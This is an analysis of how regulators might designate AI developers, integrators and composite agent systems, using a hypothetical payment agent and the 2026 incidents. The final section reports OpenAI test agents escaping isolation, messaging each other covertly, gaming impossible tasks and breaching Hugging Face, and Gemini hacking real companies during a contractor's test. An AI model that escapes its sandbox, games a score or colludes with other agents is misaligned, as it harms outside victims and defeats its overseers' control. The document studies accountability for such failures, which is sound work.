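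| Main powers | Information, inspections and recommendations | Binding rules, information, investigations and enforcement |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

British law requires the Treasury to consider how much the supplier's services matter to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The law doesn't list replaceability as a separate factor, though the Treasury could hardly judge the effect of a failure without considering it. Parliament doesn't vote on designations, and HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) expects each one to take about six months, half of that for the supplier to respond.

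The same document says the Treasury designates suppliers "at the entity rather than the service level", but the regulators then oversee only the services that matter to finance. For example, BlackRock Financial Management was designated in November 2026. BlackRock is best known for managing investors' money, but it also supplies other institutions with Aladdin, a platform for managing investments. The regulators will oversee systemic services of that kind, not the company's whole business. The designation names a legal entity, as section 113 does, but the scope of duty is closer to that of the DSA.

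A designated supplier must identify and manage the risks to those services and keep the regulators and its customers informed during major incidents. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can require self-assessments, reviews by outside experts, and tests of how the supplier would cope with specific failures. These requirements are legally binding, whereas the EU's overseers mostly have to rely on persuasion.

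The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company for the first 18 months. A year after they took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, complained that the government had not yet designated any (Lewis Silkin, *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services*, 2026). The Committee said that the Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In April the Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

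The UK Treasury designated four companies as critical third parties from 13 July: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British subsidiary (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

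The Committee has got the cloud providers it wanted designated, but not the AI providers. It doesn't seem to regard this as a defeat. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, the Committee welcomed the first four designations in July and said only that the government may need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance expands. This is much milder than its demand in January.

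### Are AI developers on either list?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft train AI models as well as renting out computers, so the overseers do oversee some AI developers, but because of their cloud services. The Treasury tells each company which of its services it considers material, and a cloud company's presence on the list doesn't show whether those services include the AI models it hosts.

If they are, the overseers could ask whether customers would keep access to a model if a data centre failed. If another developer owns the model, the cloud company could answer questions about the computers and the network, but it couldn't explain why the latest version refuses instructions that the previous one followed, or promise that the developer won't withdraw the model next month.

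European officials expect to designate an AI company eventually. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters in December that AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future, though he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected one to join the list "sooner rather than later", CNA reports. Andries also said that AI companies were interested in joining. A supplier can apply for designation, and under the rules in Springlex (2025) it must list, where it can, the designated suppliers that rely on it. An AI developer that applied would reveal which cloud companies build on its models, which is hard to learn from banks' contracts.

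Central bankers have been more specific about suppliers in general than about AI developers. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, warned at the same event that a failure, cyberattack or disruption could affect many institutions at once and threaten the financial system. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in July that critical third parties "can introduce new forms of systemic risk", quoted in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Neither gave a figure for how much finance depends on any one developer.

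The most commonly cited figure is the Treasury Committee's, that more than 75 per cent of British financial firms use AI, quoted in JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. This measures adoption rather than dependence. A bank whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that can't make payments without AI, though only the second would be in difficulty if the developer shut down. Better evidence may come in 2027, when British firms will have to report more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

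### What the registers would show about A and B

Suppose the 300 banks are in the EU, and A runs M in a data centre owned by a cloud company, K. B is easy to find because each bank must list its contract with B in its register. K is probably easy to find too, because many of the banks will rent computers from it for other purposes.

A is harder to find because it has no contract with any of the banks. Where a service supports a critical or important function, the register should also include the subcontractors that effectively underpin it. Payments are surely such a function, so A ought to appear in all 300 registers, one level below B. Whether it does depends on B telling its customers whose model it uses and on each bank recording the answer. A bank that classified the agent as a convenience for its staff could leave A out.

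The subcontractor entries matter most when a model reaches banks through many integrators. If 40 integrators each sold an agent based on M to 20 different banks, no single integrator would look especially important, but 800 banks would depend on A. The authorities could discover this only by adding up the second-level entries in all 800 registers.

They might not discover it at all if A let integrators download M and run it themselves. A would then provide no ongoing service to anyone, so it arguably wouldn't be an ICT provider under DORA. The banks would still share any flaw in M, although A's bankruptcy wouldn't interrupt their payments.

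It is harder to say whether the authorities would designate B. The incident report's average of 0.18 major incidents per firm implies that DORA covers about 19,000 firms, and the 300 that B serves are less than 2 per cent of them. But B's customers use the agent for payments, and they include Bank G, which is systemically important worldwide. If they could process payments manually for only a day or two, the case for designating B would be strong. If B were designated, the overseers could ask how it would cope without M and recommend that it keep a second model ready, but A would still have no duties of its own under DORA.

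Several developers sell capable models, and B could switch its software from A's model to another fairly quickly, but A's customers might not all be able to switch at once. Suppose A handles 25 per cent of the work that banks give to AI models, and its rivals handle the other 75 per cent with computers that could take on a tenth more. If A failed, the rivals could absorb 7.5 percentage points, less than a third of A's work. An assessment of how easily A could be replaced would miss this shortfall if it considered only the number of rivals and migration costs.

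Form3, the payments company that Britain designated in November, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue when one fails. B could try the same with models. But two models, unlike two clouds running identical software, may interpret the same ambiguous payment instruction differently, so B would have to test its agent thoroughly on both.

### Other sectors, and harm without an outage

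Both regimes cover only the financial sector's dependence on a supplier. If B also sold its agent to 300 hospitals for ordering medicines, no financial firm's register would list those contracts, and the financial authorities would have no mandate to protect the patients. Dividing customers by sector can also hide a supplier's importance. If 100 banks, 100 hospitals and 100 power companies depended on one developer, its failure would disrupt all 300, but it might not meet finance's standard for designation. Other laws may require the hospitals and power companies to manage their own suppliers, but neither DORA nor the British regime makes anyone responsible for measuring dependence across sectors.

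Oversight of critical third parties leaves a different sort of gap when a service causes harm while running normally. The FCA says that this oversight covers only the resilience of the services that these providers supply to financial firms. If M misread payment instructions at 300 banks on the same morning, regulators could reasonably call that a failure of the service. They would find it harder to call it a failure if B's lending version offered worse terms to people from certain neighbourhoods, because every server would be working and every bank would get its answers on time.

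The banks would be responsible for the unfair loans under consumer-protection and discrimination law. Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for managing their suppliers, and the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain how its existing rules apply to AI. C therefore has a duty to treat borrowers fairly but may have no way to examine the model that decides on their loans. Overseers could demand from A what C can't get, but they would first have to designate A and then persuade it that unfairness is a resilience issue.

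Agents could also cause a market shock without breaking down. If 300 banks let agents built on M manage their bond holdings, one piece of bad news might lead all the agents to sell within the same minute. The Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run stress tests for shocks of this kind. Such tests would cover the banks' combined behaviour and would not require designating anyone.

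Finally, neither a register of contracts nor a score based on usage can reveal the danger that a model poses to banks that have never used it. Beau suggested in December that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, because AI is helping people find weaknesses in software faster. Such a deadline could help protect C from thieves who used M, regardless of who M's customers were.

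## Agents built from several models and tools: designating the composite system

Integrator B builds an agent from firm A's model, firm D's small model, and software that connects both to a payment system. A and D could each test their own model thoroughly without learning what the agent can do. Some researchers therefore want duties that apply to the composite system. Deciding who should owe those duties is harder, because a composite system may have no single owner and each firm involved sees only part of it.

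### Ability that training compute doesn't measure

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) make the technical case for looking beyond the model. Rules for models assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it, so its developer can find dangerous abilities before release. The paper calls improvements from other sources "non-model gains". Two of the eleven authors work for the Centre for the Governance of AI and nine for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other firms took on some of a developer's responsibilities. However, the paper still wants developers to keep testing their models.

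One source is inference gain, which comes from using more computing power when the model runs. Suppose M finds a way into a bank's network in 2 per cent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18 per cent for ten attempts and 87 per cent for a hundred. If A allowed only ten attempts in its tests, it would badly underestimate what an attacker who made a hundred could do with the same model.

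Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that anyone can download. When researchers had it repeatedly combine and improve its own draft answers, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Those models are now old, but the effect persists. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems succeeded more often at hacking tasks when evaluators gave them larger budgets (cited in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

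Scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning can make a system more capable than the model it is built on. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for instance, joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Most products built on models don't add such significant capabilities. But a good scaffold costs very little compared with pre-training, and anybody can copy its design once it is public.

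Asset gain comes from restricted data or equipment, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. If that ratio held for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, the model would perform on the relevant tasks like one trained with 10²⁶, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The research doesn't establish how much a secret data set would add, and Goemans and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly estimate this.

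Users can also change the result even when the software stays the same. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. A later version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

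### Effects of wide use

Goemans and colleagues add two risks that appear only once many people use AI. One is monoculture, in which a shared flaw could affect B's 300 banks at once. The other is a failure that cascades from one agent to the next.

Suppose ten agents manage bond funds for ten owners. The first is set to sell if the price falls by 1 per cent, the second at 2 per cent, and so on up to 10. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. A fall of 1 per cent then makes the first agent sell, which takes the fall to 2 per cent and makes the second sell, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down by 11 per cent. Without the first agent, the price would have stopped at 1 per cent. None of the ten is faulty, and testing nine of them thoroughly would not reveal how the market behaves when the tenth joins.

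### Does the base model still set the limit?

Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. A critic could reasonably conclude that the model still limits what a scaffold can achieve, and that regulators should keep focusing on models. Goemans and colleagues reply that as the abilities available to everyone improve, more people can do something dangerous, even if the best results still require the best models. They want to add to the rules for models rather than replace them.

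Whether to designate the model or the composite system probably depends on the danger. If only the most advanced model could help design a particular weapon, controlling that model is the obvious way to prevent it. For bank fraud, a mediocre model with a good scaffold may be enough, and then the number of people who can assemble such a system matters more. The evidence for this second possibility is still fairly thin, because a small model that matches o3-mini on benchmark problems won't necessarily match it at breaking into a bank's computers.

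### Four parties who could be responsible

The table applies the main proposals to the example. K is the cloud company whose computers run M.

| Party | Can it see the risk? | Can it stop the system? | Can others identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System builder (B) | It sees the parts and its own logs, but not the inside of M | Yes, for all its customers | Its customers can, but a regulator must pick it out from thousands of builders |
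| Developer as a firm (A) | It sees requests to M, but not the rest of the agent | It can cut off M, unless others hold copies | Easily, because there are few such firms |
| Whoever delegates the task (bank C) | It sees its instructions and the results | Only its own agent | Often not, if they have dealt only with the agent |
| Cloud host (K) | It sees how much computing customers use, and content only if it monitors that | Yes, for whatever it hosts | Easily, if the agent runs on a large commercial cloud |

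B chose the parts, so it is well placed to notice that M and D's model behave differently together than they do separately. Goemans and colleagues would expect a builder to run safety tests like a developer's only if its system is much more capable than the model inside it. They would leave language-learning apps and customer-service bots to existing law. They concede that finding the important builders will be difficult.

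A regulator could give every system the same test. Suppose M alone finds 5 of 100 flaws planted in a bank's software, and B's agent finds 40. A threshold based on the agent's total would make more sense than one based on the improvement of 35, because a thief could exploit all 40 flaws, whichever part of the agent supplied the skill to find them. But somebody would have to test thousands of products and repeat the tests after updates, whereas a developer can work out its training compute from its own records. Goemans and colleagues are still calling for better ways to measure gains that come from outside the model, so a usable threshold probably won't be ready soon.

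Rules for A as a firm could require extra review before it lets a model reason for much longer or releases it with a new scaffold. The EU's code of practice already regulates some of A's internal organisation. According to the European Commission, the code requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Firm-wide rules would also suit Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of one developer whose two models are dangerous only in combination. They don't work as well for B's agent, because its models come from unrelated firms. According to Goemans and colleagues, such rules are also hard to apply to models that anyone can download, can favour established companies, and can be reduced to paperwork.

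C decides what the agent may do. Suppose it raises the agent's limit for a single payment from €10,000 to €10 million. One mistaken payment could then cost up to a thousand times as much, although nobody has changed the model or the software. Only C can make that decision safely, so it should bear some responsibility for it. Yet the AI Act requires little of deployers here, even for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires the provider to design ways for people to oversee the system, but doesn't clearly require the deployer to put complex oversight measures into practice.

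Strangers who deal with C's agent may not know that C is behind it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a public register that would link each agent to an accountable person or business, much as company registers tell people where to serve legal papers. If a legislature also required businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, the authorities could stop most of the agent's commercial activity by revoking its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether the user or the model's developer should be liable. She also thinks legislators may eventually make agents legal persons, like companies, that can own assets and be sued. An agent could then bear duties itself, though a claim against one with no money or insurance would probably recover little.

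K can switch off a customer quickly, but it would need a reason. Goemans and colleagues consider checking customers' identities, scanning some activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual computing patterns. They find these methods most promising together, for example when a suspicious request coincides with a sudden rise in computing by an unverified customer. Privacy law and confidential contracts may prevent much of this monitoring. Misuse may also be too small to notice. If B's agent sends M ten million requests a day, an attacker who sends another ten thousand through B's account increases the total by only 0.1 per cent.

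### The Commission's draft on combined systems

Whether AI is classified as high-risk under the AI Act already depends on the whole product, not only the model. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat a product's AI parts as one system if they have a combined intended purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence an individual decision. The Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product up.

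Suppose that in the version of B's agent that decides on loans, M extracts an applicant's income from bank statements and D's model uses it to calculate a credit score. By itself, this extraction might qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. Under the draft, B couldn't claim that exemption because M's output feeds the score, so the whole agent would be high-risk. A separate tool that only booked the applicant's appointment could still fall outside that classification. Having an employee approve each loan would not change the agent's classification.

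The European Commission extends this approach to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. That condition severely limits the approach, because the intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and the provider must assess it before putting the system on the market. Agents that belong to unrelated firms have no common provider to describe their joint purpose, and they don't go on the market together, so nobody has an occasion to assess them as a group.

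A single provider can't avoid the high-risk category through its terms of service alone. If B advertised its agent for every kind of banking work and prohibited its use for lending only in those terms, the European Commission would still consider the agent high-risk. A firm can also enter the high-risk category by building an agent from general tools. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that creates an agent to sift job applicants' CVs and so becomes its provider.

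The guidelines won't be binding even when final, and they cover only the classification of high-risk systems, not systemic risk. The consultation ran until 23 July. In early September, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the text as a draft, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. It is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

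### What this means for B's agent

If B's payment agent is treated as one system, B is the obvious party to hold responsible for it. B would still have few duties, because payments are not on the high-risk list, no matter how many models the agent uses.

Classifying a system by its purpose also doesn't account for what the combination can do. Suppose M is good at breaking into computers, and D's model, which D trained on messages between banks, is good at imitating a bank's internal instructions. Together, they might be able to rob banks that could resist either one alone. B doesn't intend its agent for robbery, so the draft would not classify it as high-risk, and the one-third test for modified models would miss it too.

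A's duties partly cover the risks from B's agent. Under the EU's code of practice, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, A has to test M in realistic conditions, including with tools and scaffolds, and consider coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk. A would therefore probably test M in an agent somewhat like B's. But it can't test M with D's model if it doesn't know of D, and it can't practically try every combination its customers might build. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers should ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. That is a more realistic standard for A than finding the limit of M's abilities, but A would still have to guess what its customers can add.

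Gardhouse and colleagues identify a further gap in how the Act covers companies that supply an agent's tools. Suppose firm T makes the connector through which B's agent sends payments. T provides neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so it has almost no duties under the Act. The Act requires a written agreement with suppliers only for high-risk systems, and B's payment agent isn't one. B can ask for a contract term that requires T's help, but if T refuses and has no good competitor, B may have to sell an agent with a component it can't inspect.

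These divisions also make incidents harder to report. A provider of a high-risk system or a systemic-risk model must report a serious incident when it can establish a causal link to its own product. If a payment goes to the wrong account because M wrote an ambiguous instruction, D's model classed it as routine and T's connector filled in a missing digit, each firm can plausibly blame the others. Someone would need all their records to find out what happened, and the European rules don't clearly require anyone to collect them for a payment agent.

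Gardhouse and colleagues trace these problems to a law that regulates separate technical objects and assumes that their risks stay fairly stable after release. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, go further and argue that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. The same model can write children's stories and help decide on loans, but these uses mainly share technical features such as compute, which are of little help in assessing the risks of either. They would regulate the whole "risk chain" of a particular use. For payments, that would cover T and the banks as well as A, B and D. This approach would do less about a model that gives dangerous help with almost anything, whereas a rule for the model could prevent many kinds of harm at once.

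### Agents of unrelated owners

When C's agent deals with agents at other banks, no single party has built the whole system. Suppose C owes bank X €50 million, X owes bank Y €50 million, and Y owes C €50 million. Each bank has €40 million available and has instructed its agent never to overdraw its account. Every agent waits for money to arrive before it pays, so none pays, even though the debts cancel out.

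A test of any one agent would show it following a sensible rule. B can see C's balance but not X's or Y's, and A can see even less. K has no reason to notice anything, because waiting agents use hardly any computing power. C's staff could phone the other banks and resolve the problem if they realised why the money hadn't arrived and C still employed people who knew how to do this.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with other systems. Even if that rule covered payment agents, it wouldn't solve this problem, because no agent has made an error. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that no single actor can obtain the information needed to manage agents that interact, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what firms already report under the Act. The pooled reports could help officials notice that many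 agents share a model, but officials wouldn't learn C's balance on a Tuesday morning from them, and firms would report little about payment agents outside the high-risk category.

The operator of the payment system is a more promising candidate because it can see what all three banks owe and settle the debts at the same time, as some payment systems already do. Financial regulators could require it to do this through an activity-based rule, without designating a model, a builder or a bank. They could also require every bank's agent to alert a person when a payment has waited too long.

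Agents also interact where no one operates the system as a whole. The consumer version of B's agent might order a sofa from a shop's agent, which orders the parts from a supplier's agent, and a misunderstanding could pass along the chain before any of the owners finds out. With Hadfield's register, the customer could at least look up whom to contact. Revoking an agent's registration is harder to target. If 300 banks ran their payments through one registered agent, revocation would stop all those payments at once, so the authorities would need to register each bank's agent separately or give the banks time to switch to manual processing.

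Registration is much less useful against an agent that breaks into C's network, because the agent gets in without anyone checking whether it is registered. If its owner built it from a downloaded model and ran it on rented computers, the model's developer might be unable to cut it off, and the owner might be unwilling to. The cloud hosts could still stop it, but if the owner had spread the work across five of them, each would see only part of the attack.

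## The agent intrusions of 2026: who would have been answerable under each unit

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and set their tasks, so once it recognised the agents as its own, nobody had to argue about which company was behind the attack. In other tests that year, models from Google, Meta and other developers got into outside companies while a contractor called Irregular was running them, which makes responsibility for those intrusions much easier to dispute.

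### Seven hundred agents with one owner

OpenAI's August technical report describes a routine test of hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to show what the models could do. Of the two models tested, the one that did most of the damage was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards than it had in the test.

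OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents found ways to message each other and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this and that the agents were trying to solve the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the agents coordinated. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had accidentally received impossible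 tasks, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. But most assignments came from other agents, so stopping the coordinator might not have ended the project. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help the others. METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

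METR's researchers did not examine how OpenAI supervised the test or responded to the attack, so this account comes from OpenAI itself, and it is unflattering enough to be credible. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, which they allowed to continue. On 5 July, staff investigated again and found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

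### What the law required in July

| Unit | Trigger met before the attack? | Did its duties cover the test? | Did they include anything for Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as a model | Very probably, under the EU's compute presumption | Probably | No |
| The research model | Very probably, if the AI Act applied to it | Doubtful | No |
| OpenAI, as a developer | Almost certainly, under California's SB 53 | Yes, but only for catastrophic risks | No |
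| OpenAI, as the operator of a test | No such trigger existed | Only through general law | Perhaps compensation for negligence |
| The agents as a composite system | No such trigger existed | No | No |

OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, its flagship at the time, so both very probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The risk also fits the AI Act well, since the EU's code of practice covers both cyber offence and loss of control. But the Act has an exclusion for models in development. Under the Commission's lineage rule, the duties would apply if the research model shared a pre-training run with a model already on the EU market. Otherwise OpenAI could argue that the model was only for research. OpenAI's description doesn't settle whether they shared a run, because two models can be comparable in scale without doing so. The model that did most of the damage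 may therefore have had fewer legal duties attached to it than the one that played a smaller part.

Even for Sol, the Act's requirements are in tension. It requires adversarial testing, which is roughly what OpenAI was doing, but it also requires the provider to mitigate risks that arise during development, which presumably includes keeping such tests isolated. In July the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to do so, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

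California's law was already in force and covers internal use more clearly. But a developer's framework must address only catastrophic risks, and the state's incident-reporting rules are almost as narrow. Stolen credentials and code fall far short of a catastrophe. The state could still argue that a developer unable to contain 700 agents in a test should foresee something worse.

OpenAI also had a duty that no other developer is known to share. California approved its corporate restructuring in 2025 after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, describes the agreement. OpenAI took on this duty because it wanted to restructure, so a competitor with an equally dangerous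 model would not have owed it.

The 1,200 agents would hardly count as one system, even under the Commission's draft guidelines on combined systems. The guidelines go by the purpose that a provider intends, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Yet the agents had a single owner, which should make them the easiest kind of composite system to regulate.

None of these regimes would have compensated Hugging Face. It would have to sue under general law, for instance by proving that OpenAI's carelessness caused its losses. Hacking statutes are a poor fit because they usually punish people who mean to break in. The agents also used an account at another company and an application run by a customer of the cloud service Modal. The owners of both would have to bring their own claims.

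### What a different duty could have changed

A shorter reporting deadline would have done little for Hugging Face, because such a deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't find evidence until 20 July that its agents might be responsible, and it told Hugging Face the same day.

A duty to stop would have mattered more. Such a duty could require a developer to halt any test in which an agent got online without permission, and to restart only after somebody outside the test team agreed. A team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised access by about 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the importance of the agents' messages at the time, so a rule that relied on staff to judge an anomaly's seriousness would probably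 have failed too. A rule triggered by unauthorised access alone wouldn't depend on that judgement, but it would interrupt many harmless tests, a real burden for a company that runs tests constantly.

Such a duty would have to fall on the developer or the operator. The decisions not to stop on 27 June and to resume on 7 July concerned an environment that several models used, so assigning the duty model by model would be awkward.

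Legislators could instead end the development exclusion for any model that can take actions online. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to assess the research model's persistence and teamwork before giving it hacking tasks. But an assessor who studied one agent at a time could easily have missed what 1,200 agents would do together.

A trigger for the composite system has to use a number that is known in advance. The number of agents that communicate isn't, because it grew from more than 50 within a few hours of the first message to about 1,200 by 13 July. A developer does know how many agents it plans to launch, and tens of thousands would exceed almost any threshold, but so would 20,000 agents that only sort receipts. A better trigger might combine the number with the task, and impose extra duties when a developer gives hacking tasks to more than 1,000 agents that share any equipment.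 OpenAI would have met that condition before the July test began, even though it thought it was running thousands of separate agents.

### One contractor and four developers

Irregular is an Israeli start-up that tests AI models' hacking skills for developers. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that in a test in May 2026, Google's Gemini had to obtain information from a fictional company. A real company had the same name, and a mistake in Irregular's set-up let Gemini reach the internet. Gemini got into the real company's service in one run and into two other companies' systems in later runs. Google says that the model was not the latest Gemini, and that it stopped in all three cases after recognising that it had reached real services.

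Less is public about Meta's case. Meta said in August that the incident involved neither an escape from an isolated environment nor a sophisticated cyberattack, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. If the environment was open to the internet from the start, the model would have had nothing to escape from, and the fault would lie mostly with whoever set up the environment. Google says its model was not misaligned, whereas OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models' actions in July were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

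Irregular regarded the breaches at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as a single issue and told all four developers about it in late July. The developers disclosed it separately, with Google last, in September (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

A law that attaches duties to the model would split this one fault into at least four cases. Each provider would assess its own model, and the AI Office could test Gemini thoroughly without learning anything about Irregular's network. The duties might not apply to the Gemini model. Google hasn't said which one it was, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on the EU market in May.

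Google and Meta almost certainly qualify as large frontier developers under California law, but the intrusions were nowhere near catastrophic. Google learned of them about two months late, so it could not have reported them sooner. It then decided they didn't warrant public disclosure because they hadn't harmed the companies. That reasoning shows a problem with any reporting rule based on harm, because the same open network could have led to a serious breach, and regulators would want to hear about it before that happened.

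Irregular was in the best position to prevent the intrusions because it controlled the test environment. But there is no public evidence that it has trained a model above any compute threshold or runs a service with millions of users, and it isn't a critical supplier to banks. At most, it might count as a deployer under the AI Act, with few duties. Yet four of the leading developers relied on it, much as financial firms rely on the small specialist suppliers that regulators can designate under DORA. A register of the contractors that AI developers use for dangerous tests would have revealed this shared dependence.

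The intrusion into the first company also needed a combination of a model able to hack, an open network, and two companies with the same name. On an isolated network, the shared name would have been harmless. Irregular combined these parts, so it would have been answerable under a duty on whoever assembles a composite system. That duty would be easier to apply here than to B's payment agent, because one firm could inspect the whole test before starting it.

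It is less clear who owed anything to the three companies. Google says it made sure they knew. An Irregular spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, says "affected entities were contacted as part of the investigation". Neither statement identifies a legal duty to tell them. A contract between Google and Irregular would normally give outsiders no rights, and a company that suffered a loss would have to show which of the two had been careless.

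A redesigned law could make both the developer and the contractor liable to the victim. Suppose a contractor with $20 million in assets causes $200 million of damage. A victim who can sue only the contractor recovers at most a tenth of the loss. If the developer is also liable, the victim can recover all of it, and the developer has a reason to check the contractor's network before handing over a model with reduced safeguards. The main objection is that developers might respond by running all such tests themselves, although regulators want more outside evaluation. OpenAI ran the July test in-house, and it went worse than Irregular's. Compulsory insurance for test operators might protect victims without driving small evaluators out of business, though insurers have little experience on which to base premiums.

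Investigators would also need evidence from both firms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out which safeguards were active in an incident, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. For the Gemini intrusions, Google has the training records and Irregular presumably has the records of the test environment. METR had access to OpenAI only because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. A law could instead give investigators access without the company's permission.

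### Whom the authorities pursued

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that other AI companies may receive demands later.

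The FTC's inquiry rests on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which has no threshold for compute or revenue. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the inquiry isn't simply a response to it. Consumer law is an awkward fit for a break-in at another business. The FTC may find it easier to compare what developers promised about safety with what they did, but that approach is hardest on companies that promised a lot.

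Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has likened AI to a tool that does what somebody tells it to. The comparison supports holding a company responsible, but it doesn't fit the July attack on Hugging Face well. Nobody told the agents to attack, and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their tasks.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself,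 that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

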